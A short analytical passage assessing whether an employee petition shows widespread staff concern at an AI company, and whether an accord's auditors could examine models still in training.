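"Many" is vague, and the employees who talk to journalists may be more worried than the rest. The petition suggests that the concern is real but does not show that most staff share it, since by Wang's own estimate about nine in ten had not signed. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed or preferred to keep quiet. The accord covers models in training as well as those on sale, so the new auditors could examine the models that the worried employees are concerned about, if the auditors' contracts give them access.
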